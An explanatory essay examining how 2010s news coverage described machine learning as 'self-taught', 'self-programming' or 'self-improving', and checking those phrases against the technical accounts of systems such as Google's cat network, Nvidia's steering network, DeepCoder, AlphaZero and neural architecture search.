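# How Journalists Described Machine Learning in the 2010s and What That Did to Risk Debates

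## How learning systems of the 2010s worked

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programmers write a procedure that works out the rules for a task from examples or practice, instead of writing the rules themselves. The approach dates from the 1950s, but it became front-page news only after 2012, when a technique called deep learning began to beat older methods at recognising images and speech. Reporters had to explain it to readers who were new to it, and they settled on a few phrases. They wrote that the machines had "taught themselves" or "programmed themselves", and described them as self-improving or autonomous. In one famous case, they reported that the machines had made up their own language.

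Each phrase implies something about who sets the task, who picks the material, and who decides when the work is finished. Checking these implications takes only a little technical knowledge.

### Training, step by step

Most of the systems in the news were neural networks. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three of the researchers behind deep learning, described the usual way to build one in a review for *Nature*. People first collect labelled data, such as photographs of houses, cars, people and pets. They also choose the network's structure. A neural network is a large formula made of layers of simple units, and each unit adds up weighted signals from the layer before and passes on the result. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training changes and that determine the network's output. LeCun and colleagues compare them to knobs, and a typical system in 2015 could have hundreds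 of millions.

People then choose an objective, the measure that training raises or lowers. Engineers call it a loss when lower is better and a reward when higher is better. For the photographs, the loss measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. People also choose an updating rule. The standard one, stochastic gradient descent, takes a few examples at a time and calculates, for every parameter, whether a tiny increase would raise or lower the loss. It then nudges each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The computer repeats this over many small batches until the average loss stops falling. Engineers then measure the result on a test set of examples not used in training.

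A model with a single parameter shows the whole process. Suppose someone wants to predict a taxi fare from the length of the ride, and picks the formula fare = w × distance, where w is the parameter. The data consist of one ride: 2 kilometres for 6 dollars. The loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)². The rule is to work out the slope of the loss at the current w, which is 4 × (2w − 6), multiply it by 0.05, and subtract the result from w. The 0.05 is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and a person chose that too. Starting from w = 1, two steps go like this:

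| | w | Predicted fare | Squared error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 2.00 | 16.00 | −16.00 |
| After step 1 | 1.80 | 3.60 | 5.76 | −9.60 |
| After step 2 | 2.28 | 4.56 | 2.07 | −5.76 |

Each step closes 40 per cent of the remaining gap between w and 3, the value that fits the ride exactly. The program calculated 2.28 itself, but a person decided that it should price taxi rides, gave it the ride to learn from and defined what counted as an error.

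If training stops here and the model is put to use, it returns 11.40 dollars for a 5-kilometre ride, where the true rate would give 15. It will still return 11.40 after ten thousand more rides, because using a model only reads its parameters, which change only during training.

News stories easily lost this difference between training and use. Most products of the 2010s ran with fixed parameters and improved when engineers trained and released a new version. Lewis-Kraus (2016), for example, reported in *The Great A.I. Awakening* that Google Translate improved overnight in November 2016 by roughly as much as the old system had in its entire lifetime. A team that grew to more than a hundred people had worked on the change for nine months. Some systems, such as those that ranked advertisements, often kept adjusting to new clicks, though engineers had fixed the objective and the updating rule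 beforehand.

### Labels, no labels and rewards

Supervised learning, or learning from labelled examples, was the most common form. A typical case is the network that set off the boom in 2012, described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained its 60 million parameters on 1.2 million images that people had already sorted into 1,000 classes. On test images, the correct class was missing from the network's five best guesses 17 per cent of the time, a considerable improvement on earlier systems. The researchers chose the layers and people supplied the labels, but the network learned during training which visual features, such as edges and shapes, distinguished one class from another. Specialists had built such features by hand for decades, and LeCun and colleagues considered it the key aspect of deep learning that "these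 layers of features are not designed by human engineers". Yoshua Bengio, one of LeCun's co-authors, told general readers in Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* (2016) that current algorithms needed "close involvement by a human" for best results, but that the field's principles would ultimately "let machines teach themselves".

Learning without labels also has an objective, although it sounds closer to self-teaching. In the mid-2000s, researchers trained networks to reconstruct their own input. The loss was the difference between the original and the network's copy, so the data supplied the correct answers. LeCun and colleagues recount that this worked remarkably well for recognizing handwritten digits and detecting pedestrians when labels were scarce, usually with a final round of labelled training. Networks that learn to predict the next word of a text work on the same principle.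 People still choose the texts and set prediction as the objective.

In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, and the updating rule adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. It has no answer sheet to learn from. In a board game, the reward can be as simple as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. No one marks the individual moves, so much of the difficulty lies in working out which ones contributed to the result. In self-play, the system plays against a copy or an earlier version of itself, and these games produce its data. Self-play is the form of reinforcement learning least like a classroom, but people still write the rules of the game into the software and choose to reward winning.

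Set side by side, the decisions in a typical project of the 2010s fell out as follows.

| Decision | Labelled examples | No labels | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | People gather and label it | People gather it | People supply the game or simulator; the system's own actions generate the data |
| Objective | People: match the labels | People: reconstruct or predict the input | People: earn reward, such as a win |
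| Structure | People | People | People |
| Updating rule | People | People | People |
| Stopping point | People | People | People |
| Parameter values | Training algorithm | Training algorithm | Training algorithm |
| Features or tactics that result | Nobody specifies them | Nobody specifies them | Nobody specifies them |

Of the rows that people decided, only structure has a partial exception. From about 2016 some researchers wrote search programs that tried many network layouts and kept the best, although the researchers still chose the available parts and how to score the layouts. The surprises came from the two bottom rows. A headline about a tactic that no human had shown the machine concerns the last row and may well have been true. But people set the objective, so headlines about a machine that decided to learn Go were false in the 2010s.

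### The news events, 2012 to 2019

- June 2012: Google researchers report that a network trained on unlabelled frames from YouTube videos has come to respond to cats.
- February 2015: DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, publishes a system that learned dozens of Atari video games from the screen and the score.
- March 2016: DeepMind's AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, at the board game Go.
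- November 2016: Google Translate switches to neural networks for its main languages.
- May 2017: Google presents AutoML, software that designs neural networks.
- July 2017: Facebook's negotiating chatbots make headlines for drifting away from ordinary English.
- October 2017: DeepMind publishes AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by self-play without any human games.
- March 2018: An Uber test car in self-driving mode kills a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.
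- February 2019: The research company OpenAI holds back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

### Precedents from 1958 and 1959

Journalists were using words like "learns" and "brain" for machines long before deep learning. On 7 July 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, presented the perceptron, an early neural network, to the national press at the US Weather Bureau near Washington. The Navy's research office had paid for the work. Dobson and Mosteirin (2025) conclude in *Perceptron* that the reporters probably saw a simulation on an ordinary IBM computer. The machine learned to tell punch cards with a square on the left from those with a square on the right after 30 or 40 examples, and then got it right 97 per cent of the time over 100 trials. The *New York Times* headline was "New Navy Device Learns by Doing". The story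 included a forecast that later perceptrons would recognise people and translate speech instantly, and Rosenblatt's remark that one could in principle build brains that were conscious of their own existence. Herbert Nichols of the *Christian Science Monitor* explained the squares clearly, but wrote of a system that could identify things "without any human training or control". Five days after its first report, the *Times* ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*.

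Human training was central to the method. Dobson and Mosteirin quote Rosenblatt's 1957 description, in which the operator shows the machine a series of squares while holding one signal light on, then a series of circles while holding another on, "forcing" the right response each time. Film from the mid-1960s shows a researcher using a switch marked "wrong / right" to correct the perceptron's guesses about photographs of faces.

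In the preface to *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) complained that the popular press had shown the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and cited an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster. He listed the coverage among three reasons why other scientists had turned against the perceptron project, but gave more weight to colleagues who mistook a model of the brain for an attempt at engineering. He did not mention his own part in the publicity. By Dobson and Mosteirin's account, his initial proposal had already promised a machine capable of programming itself. In December 1958 he told *The New Yorker* that his Navy sponsor disliked loose talk of mechanical brains, then talked that way himself. Similar descriptions are still in use. Dartmouth's *A Forgotten Pioneer of AI, Recovered Through Poetry and Biography* (2026), an interview with Dobson and Mosteirin about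 their book, introduces the perceptron as a machine that "could teach itself".

Arthur Samuel of IBM was more careful in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), where he hoped that learning from experience would remove the need for "much of this detailed programming effort". Writers often credit him with defining machine learning as the ability to learn "without being explicitly programmed", but that line does not appear in the body of the paper, and his claim there is narrower. Samuel's program judged a position by adding up 16 weighted terms at a time from his list of 38. One copy, Alpha, adjusted its weights after every move, while another, Beta, kept its weights fixed for the whole game. When Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights, and after three failures the program made a drastic change to Alpha's scoring. Samuel could intervene by hand if learning went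 wrong. After 28 games, people who played the program called it a better-than-average player, though it still could not win a simple ending with two kings against one.

Samuel's program could not change the rule that having more pieces than the opponent is good. Samuel explained that he fixed this rule because, if it were reversed, the program would learn to get better and better at giving its pieces away. He also wanted the program to invent its own scoring terms, but found no satisfactory way to make it do so.

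Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) that his improved program still could not outplay the masters, but by then many people thought it could. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, his work left the false impression that checkers was a solved game, and researchers moved on to chess and largely ignored checkers for more than 25 years.

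## "Self-taught" and "self-programming"

A headline about a machine that taught or programmed itself can mean three different things:

- Nobody wrote the machine's rules by hand.
- The machine wrote its own program.
- No human determined what the machine does.

The claim about hand-written rules is true of trained networks, since nobody wrote the rule by which such a network labels a photograph "cat". Whether training wrote the program depends on what "program" means. Training produced the parameters, but people wrote the instructions that the computer carries out, including those for adjusting the parameters. The claim that no human determined the behaviour is false of the systems that made the news in the 2010s.

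Reporters could avoid stating that last claim and still lead readers to it, because the phrases invite a short argument:

1. No person wrote the system's rules.
2. If no person wrote the rules, the machine wrote them itself.
3. Whoever writes the rules determines what the system does.
4. So the machine determined what it does, and no person did.

In the claim that "the machine wrote them itself," "the machine" can mean either the training algorithm, which people wrote, or the trained model, which does not exist until training has run and so cannot have written them. In the taxi example, the updating rule, not the fare formula, produced the value 2.28.

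The argument wrongly assumes that only the writer of the rules determines the behaviour. Programmers usually write in a language such as C++, and a program called a compiler translates this into the machine code that the chip runs. Nobody writes that machine code by hand, yet we still accept that people determined what a spreadsheet does. People can determine a result by fixing the things it follows from, and we can test whether they did by changing one of their decisions and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If the 2-kilometre ride had cost 8 dollars instead of 6, the same program would have settled on w = 4, and a 5-kilometre ride would have cost 20 dollars instead of 15.

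The comparison with a compiler has a limit. A compiler preserves what the programmer wrote, so the programmer can generally work out what the machine code will do. Training fills in thousands or millions of values that nobody specified, and the result can surprise the people who set it up. Reporters could have written that no human foresaw everything the system would do, which would have been both accurate and interesting.

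### Google's cat network

*How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000* (Markoff, *New York Times*, June 2012) reported that a Google neural network "taught itself to recognize cats" after scientists turned it loose on the internet. Jeff Dean, one of the project's leaders, told Markoff that it "basically invented the concept of a cat". Smithsonian Magazine's follow-up, *With No Human Supervision, 16,000 Computers Learn to Recognize Cats*, took the researchers' term "unsupervised" literally, but in machine learning the term only means that the training examples have no labels.

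*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes training a network with a billion parameters on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. The network did not browse the internet for these frames, which had no labels indicating whether they showed cats. The researchers gave it the objective of reconstructing each image from a compressed version and grouping similar features together.

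The network never labelled a cat either. The researchers looked for a unit that responded to cats, reasoning that cats were common on YouTube. They assembled 10,000 photographs of cat faces and 18,409 other images, ran them all through the network, measured how well each unit's signal separated the two groups, and reported the best unit. They did the same for human faces.

| Share of test images sorted correctly | Human faces | Cat faces |
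|---|---|---|
| Answering "no" every time | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit before any training | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Best unit after training | 81.7% | 74.8% |
| Best unit after training without face images | 72.5% | not tested |

The best cat unit beat a policy of always answering "no" by ten percentage points. That was a real finding, since nobody had given the network the category, but it was far from reliable recognition. For the test in the last row, which bears on human control, the researchers used existing face-detecting software to remove every training image in which it found a face, then trained the network again. The best face unit then did no better than a simple filter, which shows that the original network had come to respond to faces because people had chosen material full of them.

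Markoff also reported that the system had roughly doubled the accuracy of earlier work at recognising 20,000 kinds of object. That result came from a separate stage, in which the researchers trained the network on labelled photographs from ImageNet, the human-sorted collection behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition. Accuracy rose from a previous best of 9.3 per cent to 15.8 per cent, a gain of 70 per cent. The same network reached 13.6 per cent when the researchers skipped the unlabelled stage, so about a third of the improvement came from learning without labels. Markoff included a caution that would have improved most retellings. Andrew Ng, who led the work with Dean, had a gut feeling that "we still don't quite have the right algorithm yet".

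### Nvidia's car

Will Knight opened MIT Technology Review's *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI* (2017) with an experimental car that the chip maker Nvidia had tested in New Jersey. He wrote that the car "didn't follow a single instruction provided by an engineer or programmer" and that its software "had taught itself to drive by watching a human do it". According to Knight, the network issued the commands for the steering wheel, the brakes and other systems.

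*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016), the engineers' own account, differs on each point. The network produced only a steering command, so it could not work the brakes. The test excluded lane changes and turns from one road to another. The training data came from about 72 hours of human driving, with three cameras behind the windscreen and a computer recording the steering. Staff labelled the footage by road type, weather and what the driver was doing, kept only the lane-keeping footage, and increased the share of curves so that the network would not favour driving straight. Training minimised the squared difference between the network's steering and the desired steering. The network had only 250,000 parameters, and engineers had fixed its first layer by hand.

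Footage of human driving was also not enough to train the network. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so their footage contains few examples of getting back to it, and a network trained only on that footage would let the car drift slowly off the road. The engineers therefore added images from side cameras, and others they had shifted and rotated by computer, to show the road as it would look from a badly placed car. For each of these images they calculated the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. Part of what the network learned was therefore a correction that engineers had worked out.

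On a typical drive from Nvidia's office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, the car steered itself about 98 per cent of the time. It also drove ten miles of a divided highway without a human taking over. In simulator tests, the team counted each takeover as six seconds of lost autonomy. If takeovers on the road also lasted six seconds, 98 per cent autonomy would mean a takeover about every five minutes.

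Knight was right that nobody had written rules for finding the road. The project aimed to avoid a pile of "if, then, else" rules, and Bojarski and colleagues found that the network had learned to detect the edges of an unpaved road although they had never trained it to do so. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) reports that the best version of its successor could steer on highways for about 500 kilometres on average before a person had to take over. Separate systems prepared the video it received and turned its planned path into steering.

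### The "brainlike" chips

The *New York Times* returned to the theme on its front page in December 2013. In *Brainlike Computers, Learning From Experience*, Markoff (2013) wrote that computers had "entered the age when they are able to learn from their own mistakes". He was describing neuromorphic processors, chips whose circuits imitate networks of nerve cells. They "are not 'programmed'", he explained. Instead, their connections carry weights that change as data flows into the chip.

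The chips Markoff described were unusual for the time, since most learning systems in use ran with fixed parameters. But engineers supply the rule that such a chip uses to adjust its weights, so "not programmed" is accurate only for the weights. The article reported no measured results for any such chip, and the first commercial version had not yet been released.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, replied four days after the story went online with *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again* in *The New Yorker* (Marcus, 2014). He objected mainly to the idea that anything new had begun. He wrote that there was "nothing new in teaching computers to learn from their mistakes" and reminded the *Times* of its own headline about the perceptron. Neuromorphic chips dated from the 1980s, as Markoff's article acknowledged. The psychologist Steven Pinker emailed Marcus, "We're back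 in 1985!", referring to the last time the mainstream press had made so much of neural networks.

Marcus was right that the technique was old. Samuel's checkers program was adjusting its weights after every move in 1959. His forecast was less accurate. He and his collaborator Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, had tried a Stanford program that judged the mood of film reviews, and it marked "This is not a book to be ignored" as negative. Marcus took this as a sign that software able to read a newspaper as well as a person was a long way off. About a decade later, language models could summarise a newspaper and answer questions about it. Describing an old technique as new can mislead readers into expecting an imminent leap or, once they know the history, into expecting no progress at all.

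### DeepCoder and the stolen code

DeepCoder, a system from Microsoft Research and the University of Cambridge, seemed to program in the ordinary sense. In February 2017 *New Scientist* described it as "piecing together lines of code taken from existing software". Boing Boing repeated those words in *AI learns to write code the old-fashioned way* (2017) and added "stealing!" to the headline. Within a week an Armenian news site ran the headline *AI learns to write its own code by stealing from other programs* (2017). *Software Synthesis Learns By Example*, a news item in the computer professionals' magazine Communications of the ACM, gave a similar account, describing DeepCoder as searching "a database of code snippets".

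*DeepCoder* (Balog, Gaunt and colleagues, 2016) used no such database. It used a small programming language, invented for the paper, with 34 functions such as "sort the list" or "multiply every number by 4". A computer generated the training programs by combining these functions. Each problem consisted of five example inputs with their correct outputs, and the answer was a program of at most five function calls that produced the right output for all five.

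One of their examples starts from this list:

−17, −3, 4, 11, 0, −5, −9, 13, 6, 6, −8, 11

The program should turn it into this one:

−12, −20, −32, −36, −68

Every number in the output is negative and a multiple of 4, and the numbers run from highest to lowest. These clues suggest the solution, a program that keeps the negative numbers, multiplies them by 4, sorts them and reverses the order. The neural network learned to use such clues to estimate how likely each of the 34 functions was to appear in the program.

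The network only estimated which functions a program was likely to use. An ordinary search procedure, written by people, then tried combinations, starting with the likeliest functions, until one fitted all five examples. On programs of three function calls, one search method needed 861 milliseconds per problem to solve 60 per cent of the test set without the network and 27 milliseconds with it. Another method became only about three times faster. The researchers also trained a network to write whole programs by itself, but it matched the other methods only on programs of one or two calls.

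"Its own code" was misleading as well. DeepCoder's programs sorted lists and counted numbers. They did not change DeepCoder.

Marc Brockschmidt, one of the researchers, corrected the record in Nextgov's *Microsoft's AI is Learning to Write Code by Itself, Not Steal It* (2017), explaining that DeepCoder searches through every program below a set length that its small language allows. Stephen Merity, an AI researcher at Salesforce, collected the headlines in *Stop saying DeepCoder steals code from StackOverflow*. He did not much blame the early reporters, whose phrase "piecing together lines of code" was a simplification that helped general readers, in articles that often mentioned the five-line limit. Later writers turned the phrase into copying and then into theft, and dropped the five-line limit. "Theft" also suggests an intention, which the search procedure did not have.

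### What the description got right

Some of the people who used this language were describing a real change in how people make software. One example is Jason Tanz's June 2016 cover story for Wired, *the rise of artificial intelligence and the end of code*. Its online headline was "Soon We Won't Program Computers. We'll Train Them Like Dogs", which NextDraft passed on to its subscribers in *See Spot Code*. The dog comparison is better than "self-taught", because a trained dog has a trainer. Tanz wrote that "humans still have to train these systems", and quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who thought only a few hundred people in the world could train them really well.

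Tanz kept to this view in a radio interview summarised in The World's *The advancement of A.I. has the potential to fundamentally change* (2016). He did not expect coding to disappear soon. The idea for the story had come from Andy Rubin, a founder of Android, who was a little sad that programmers were moving to a more abstract kind of control and could not open up the system to see how it worked. The broadcaster went further in its introduction, asking what happens when humans "no longer control the code", whereas Tanz had described people controlling software by other means.

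In a 2016 article for Scientific American, Yoshua Bengio explained why programmers needed those other means. People know a great deal that they cannot put into explicit steps, such as how to understand speech or drive a car, so nobody can program it directly. A machine can often learn it from examples. Bengio also said a self-driving car's success could be measured by how closely it imitates competent human drivers, a standard that comes from people.

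The fullest defence of "self-programming" came from Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at the car maker Tesla, in *Software 2.0* (2017). Karpathy proposed that a network's parameters are code in a language suited to computers, not people. "No human is involved in writing this code," he wrote, because typical networks have millions of parameters. In his account, people specify a goal, such as matching a set of examples or winning at Go, and sketch the network's structure, then leave a search procedure to find parameters that work. He compared training to compiling, with the data set as the source code.

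Karpathy's version makes "the machine wrote its own program" true by definition, but people stay in charge by choosing the data instead of writing the rules. He expected programming teams to split in two. Some people would collect, correct and extend the labelled examples, and others would maintain the training software. When a network failed on a rare case, the first group would fix it by adding more examples of that case.

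Vicki Boykis, a data scientist, thought Karpathy still gave human judgement too little room. Boykis (2017) argued that a neural network cannot create or clean the data it starts from, and that interpreting its output is best left to people. Her objection applies more to Karpathy's slogan than to his essay, which said that most of the work now went into curating and cleaning data. Neither thought the networks of 2017 ran without people, and they disagreed mostly about how much credit the search procedure deserves.

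### "No one really knows"

The subtitle of Knight's article was about a different matter, on which the press was largely right: "No one really knows how the most advanced algorithms do what they do." His best example was Deep Patient, a program that researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had trained on the records of about 700,000 people. It predicted a wide range of diseases and was surprisingly good at anticipating schizophrenia, which doctors find very hard to predict. Joel Dudley, who led the team, could not explain how it did this, and told Knight, "We can build these models, but we don't know how they work."

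"How it works" has two meanings here. Engineers know exactly how a network calculates, and could print out all 250,000 parameters of Nvidia's steering network and repeat every multiplication. But they lack an explanation that gives the reason for a particular output and predicts what the network will do with a new input. Bojarski and colleagues admitted that they could not clearly separate the parts of their network that recognised the road from the parts that steered. Karpathy, an enthusiast, wrote that it was "very hard to tell how" large networks work. He expected people in many fields to have to choose between a 90 per cent accurate model they understood and a 99 per cent accurate one they did not.

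Knight overstated the point when he wrote that computers had programmed themselves "in ways we cannot understand". Researchers were finding partial explanations, one network at a time. Le and colleagues had calculated which image would excite their face unit most, and the result looked like a face. Bojarski and colleagues displayed the signals inside the steering network and saw the outline of an unpaved road, but mostly noise when they showed the network a forest. In the month Knight's article appeared, Nvidia's engineers published *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017), a paper about how the same network steers.

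Despite this opacity, it is wrong to claim that no human determined the behaviour, because people chose the hospital records and the driving footage. But the opacity does weaken their control, because they cannot read the finished parameters to check that training produced what they wanted. They have to test the system, and a test covers only the situations that someone thought of. Karpathy warned that networks could fail silently, for instance by adopting biases from data sets too large for people to examine. Bojarski and colleagues wrote that they still needed ways to verify their network's robustness. The roboticist Alan Winfield, in another article in Scientific American, imagined an investigator asking about a serious crash and hearing only "We just don't understand why the car did that."

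This part of the coverage also mattered most for debates about risk. Concern about deploying systems that nobody could fully explain did not depend on the machines having taught themselves anything.

### Writing ordinary code in 2026

Software that writes ordinary programs was the most exaggerated part of the story in 2017, and it has changed the most since. In February 2022 DeepMind presented AlphaCode, which wrote programs from problem descriptions in English, whereas DeepCoder had worked only from examples. Davis (2022), who had tested the film-review program with Marcus, called AlphaCode an astonishing accomplishment in *A short comment on AlphaCode*. AlphaCode's programs were often 20 lines long and intricate. Davis also pointed out a headline claiming that DeepMind considered its system as good as an average human programmer, which DeepMind had not said. AlphaCode had learned from public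 code written by people, so the idea of an AI drawing on existing software, wrong in 2017, had become roughly right.

By 2026, headlines about self-programming AI were no longer much of an exaggeration. In March, Clive Thompson reported on AI coding for the *New York Times Magazine* after speaking to more than 70 developers, according to the programmer Simon Willison, who was one of them. AI was writing close to 100 per cent of the code at the start-ups Thompson visited and not quite 50 per cent at Google (quoted in Slashdot's *Will AI Bring 'the End of Computer Programming As We Know It'?*). Willison (2026) told Thompson that programming had moved so fast partly because developers can make the AI run its code and see whether it works. Karpathy had similarly predicted in 2017 that learned software would take over wherever a computer could check results repeatedly.

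Most of this code is in ordinary programming languages, so people can read it, whereas nobody can usefully read a network's parameters. People also still ask for the code. A senior engineer at Amazon told Thompson that jobs long put off now took "a six-minute conversation and a 'Go do that.'" But some newer developers said they could feel their skills weakening, and they would need those skills to check the result.

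## "Self-improving"

"Self-improving" implies more than "self-programming" because it suggests that a system's work makes the system itself better. The programs DeepCoder wrote never improved DeepCoder. Reporters in the 2010s used "self-improving", and related phrases such as "AI that builds AI", for three processes that existed: training, self-play, and automated design, in which one system proposes designs for another and a program tests them. The words also suggested recursive self-improvement, which did not exist. In recursive self-improvement, a system improves its own ability to make improvements, so each round makes the next one stronger.

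| | What gets better | What makes it better | Does the improved thing take over the improving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's parameters | An updating rule that people wrote | No |
| Self-play | The parameters of the playing network | The same kind of rule, working on games that the network plays | In part: a better network supplies better practice games |
| Automated design | The designs, and the program that proposes them | A search method that people wrote | Not in the 2010s, when the designs were mostly for image classifiers |
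| Recursive self-improvement | The system's skill at improving systems | The system | Yes, by definition |

The taxi-fare model is an example of ordinary training. The rule stayed the same and the steps shrank, whereas an explosion would need them to grow. Further training would never have moved the parameter past 3.

### Self-play, from AlphaGo to AlphaZero

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, owed only part of its strength to self-play. Its engineers first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it by having it play against itself. AlphaGo Zero, introduced in October 2017, was trained without human games. AlphaZero, introduced two months later, lacked several of its predecessor's Go-specific features, and DeepMind also used it for chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

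Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe AlphaZero's training as a loop:

1. A neural network takes in a board position and returns a probability for each possible move, along with a number between −1 and 1 that estimates how the game will end.
2. Before each move, a search procedure simulates 800 lines of play. It favours moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet tried often. The share of simulations that each move receives becomes the search's recommendation.
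3. The program picks moves for both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules give the result: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss.
4. The updating rule shifts the network's estimate towards the actual result, and its move probabilities towards the search's recommendations.
5. The updated network plays the next games.

This example of step 4 uses invented numbers. A player has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The search spends 200 of its 800 simulations on A, 520 on B and 80 on C, so it recommends 25, 65 and 10 per cent. The network's estimate of the result is 0.2, slightly in the player's favour, but the player loses.

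Training lowers a loss with two main parts. The first is the squared error on the result, (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The second is the mismatch between the two sets of percentages, −(0.25 × ln 0.5 + 0.65 × ln 0.3 + 0.10 × ln 0.2), or about 1.12, which would fall to 0.86 if the network's percentages matched the search's exactly. (A small third term keeps the parameters from growing too large.) The update therefore makes B more likely and A and C less likely, and it lowers the estimate for the position.

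The method works because the search looks ahead and usually improves on the network's first guess. The network learns to guess immediately what the search took 800 simulations to find, so the next search starts from better guesses. Ordinary training on labelled photographs lacks this feedback, because a better cat classifier does not produce better photographs of cats to train on.

But the feedback changed only the parameters, not the search procedure, updating rule or network structure that DeepMind's engineers had designed. The engineers also set the learning rate at 0.2, cut it three times until it reached 0.0002, and stopped training after 700,000 steps. In AlphaGo Zero, a new version became the source of practice games only if it beat the best earlier version in 55 per cent of their games, a test that resembles one in Samuel's checkers program of 1959. AlphaZero dropped the test and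 always used the latest parameters.

Silver and colleagues call this learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate, with no knowledge of the game beyond its rules. They are candid about what the engineers supplied:

- the full rules, which the search used to work out future positions and to recognise and score a finished game
- a way of encoding the board as a stack of grids (119 of them for chess) and the possible moves as a list of 4,672
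- a limit on the length of a game
- the typical number of legal moves, which set how much randomness to add to the search

Stockfish, the leading chess program that AlphaZero played, scored positions with a formula full of human judgements about such things as pawn structure and king safety. AlphaZero was given no such chess strategy, and during training it came to play all twelve of the most common human openings. The phrase "without human knowledge" fairly described its strategy but not the whole system.

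### Chess in four hours

Many headlines reported that AlphaZero had mastered chess in four hours. The figure comes from the AlphaZero paper, which also gives the numbers needed to interpret it.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to pass a leading program | 4 hours (Stockfish) | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | 8 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee) |
| Total training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
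| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Opponent in the final match | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero after three days' training |
| Wins, draws and losses in 100 games | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, none, 40 |

After four hours of training, AlphaZero's rating passed Stockfish's in test games with one second per move. The version that won the match, at one minute per move, had trained for nine hours.

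Clock time also understates the amount of practice. Google ran 5,000 of its specialised AI chips to generate the games and another 64 to train the networks. The 5,000 chips produced roughly 19 million games in four hours, which would have taken a single chip more than two years. A person playing ten games a day would need about 5,000 years to play that many. The four hours exclude the time DeepMind had already spent developing the method for Go.

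Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each of the three games it played. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. The training method was general, and people applied it to each game.

AlphaZero's self-play could not turn into recursive self-improvement because skill at chess does not help a program write a better learning algorithm, and AlphaZero had no means of changing its own. Self-play also depended on a perfect simulator and an indisputable score, which board games provide but most research does not.

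### "AI that builds AI"

Automated design looked more like self-improvement. When Google presented AutoML in May 2017, reporters described it as AI that builds its own AI. The research behind it began with *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016). The two Google researchers trained a small network, called the controller, to write descriptions of other networks. A computer built and trained each of these "child networks". The controller's reward was the child network's accuracy on images held back from training, and its descriptions gradually improved.

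The task was to sort small pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, into ten classes. For each layer, the controller picked one of four heights and four widths for the filters, which are small pattern detectors, and one of four options for the number of filters. That makes 64 combinations per layer and about 10²⁷ designs for a 15-layer network, before counting the ways to connect the layers. The controller tried 12,800 designs. Zoph and Le had it start with six-layer networks and add two layers after every 1,600 attempts.

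The researchers tried several versions of the search, and the results depended a good deal on their own choices. Strides and pooling in the table are two ways of shrinking an image as it passes through a network.

| Design | Layers | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Controller chooses filters and connections only | 15 | 5.50% |
| Controller also chooses strides | 20 | 6.01% |
| Researchers fix the places of two pooling layers and group the other layers in threes | 39 | 4.47% |
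| The same, after researchers add 40 filters to every layer | 39 | 3.65% |
| DenseNet, a human design | 100 | 3.74% |
| A larger DenseNet with an extra technique | 190 | 3.46% |

Giving the controller more to decide made the result worse, and the error rate reached 3.65 per cent only after people made a final change by hand. That was 0.09 percentage points better than the comparable human design, or nine fewer mistakes on 10,000 test images. It was a respectable result for a new method, although a human design still held the record.

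It also took a lot of computing power. *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), a survey of the field, reports that it used 800 graphics chips for three to four weeks. Four weeks is 22,400 chip-days, or about 61 years of work for one chip.

Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, cut the cost by giving the controller less to design. They laid out the whole network by hand and left it to find two building blocks, which people then stacked. Each block combined operations from a list of 13 that the researchers had picked because they were common in published work. The search took 500 chips four days, or 2,000 chip-days. (Their footnote gives the totals in hours, but the arithmetic yields days, and *SNAS* (2018), a later paper on the same problem, lists the cost as 1,800 GPU-days.)

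The resulting network, NASNet, correctly classified 82.7 per cent of ImageNet's test photographs, 1.2 percentage points more than the best published human design. An unpublished human design had matched that accuracy but needed nearly twice as many calculations per image.

Zoph and colleagues also ran a control that deserved more attention than it got, in which they replaced the trained controller with random choices from the same menu. The trained controller's best network was more than one percentage point better, but random choice still did reasonably well. They took this as a sign that the menu was well constructed, so much of the credit for the "AI-built" networks belonged to the people who wrote it.

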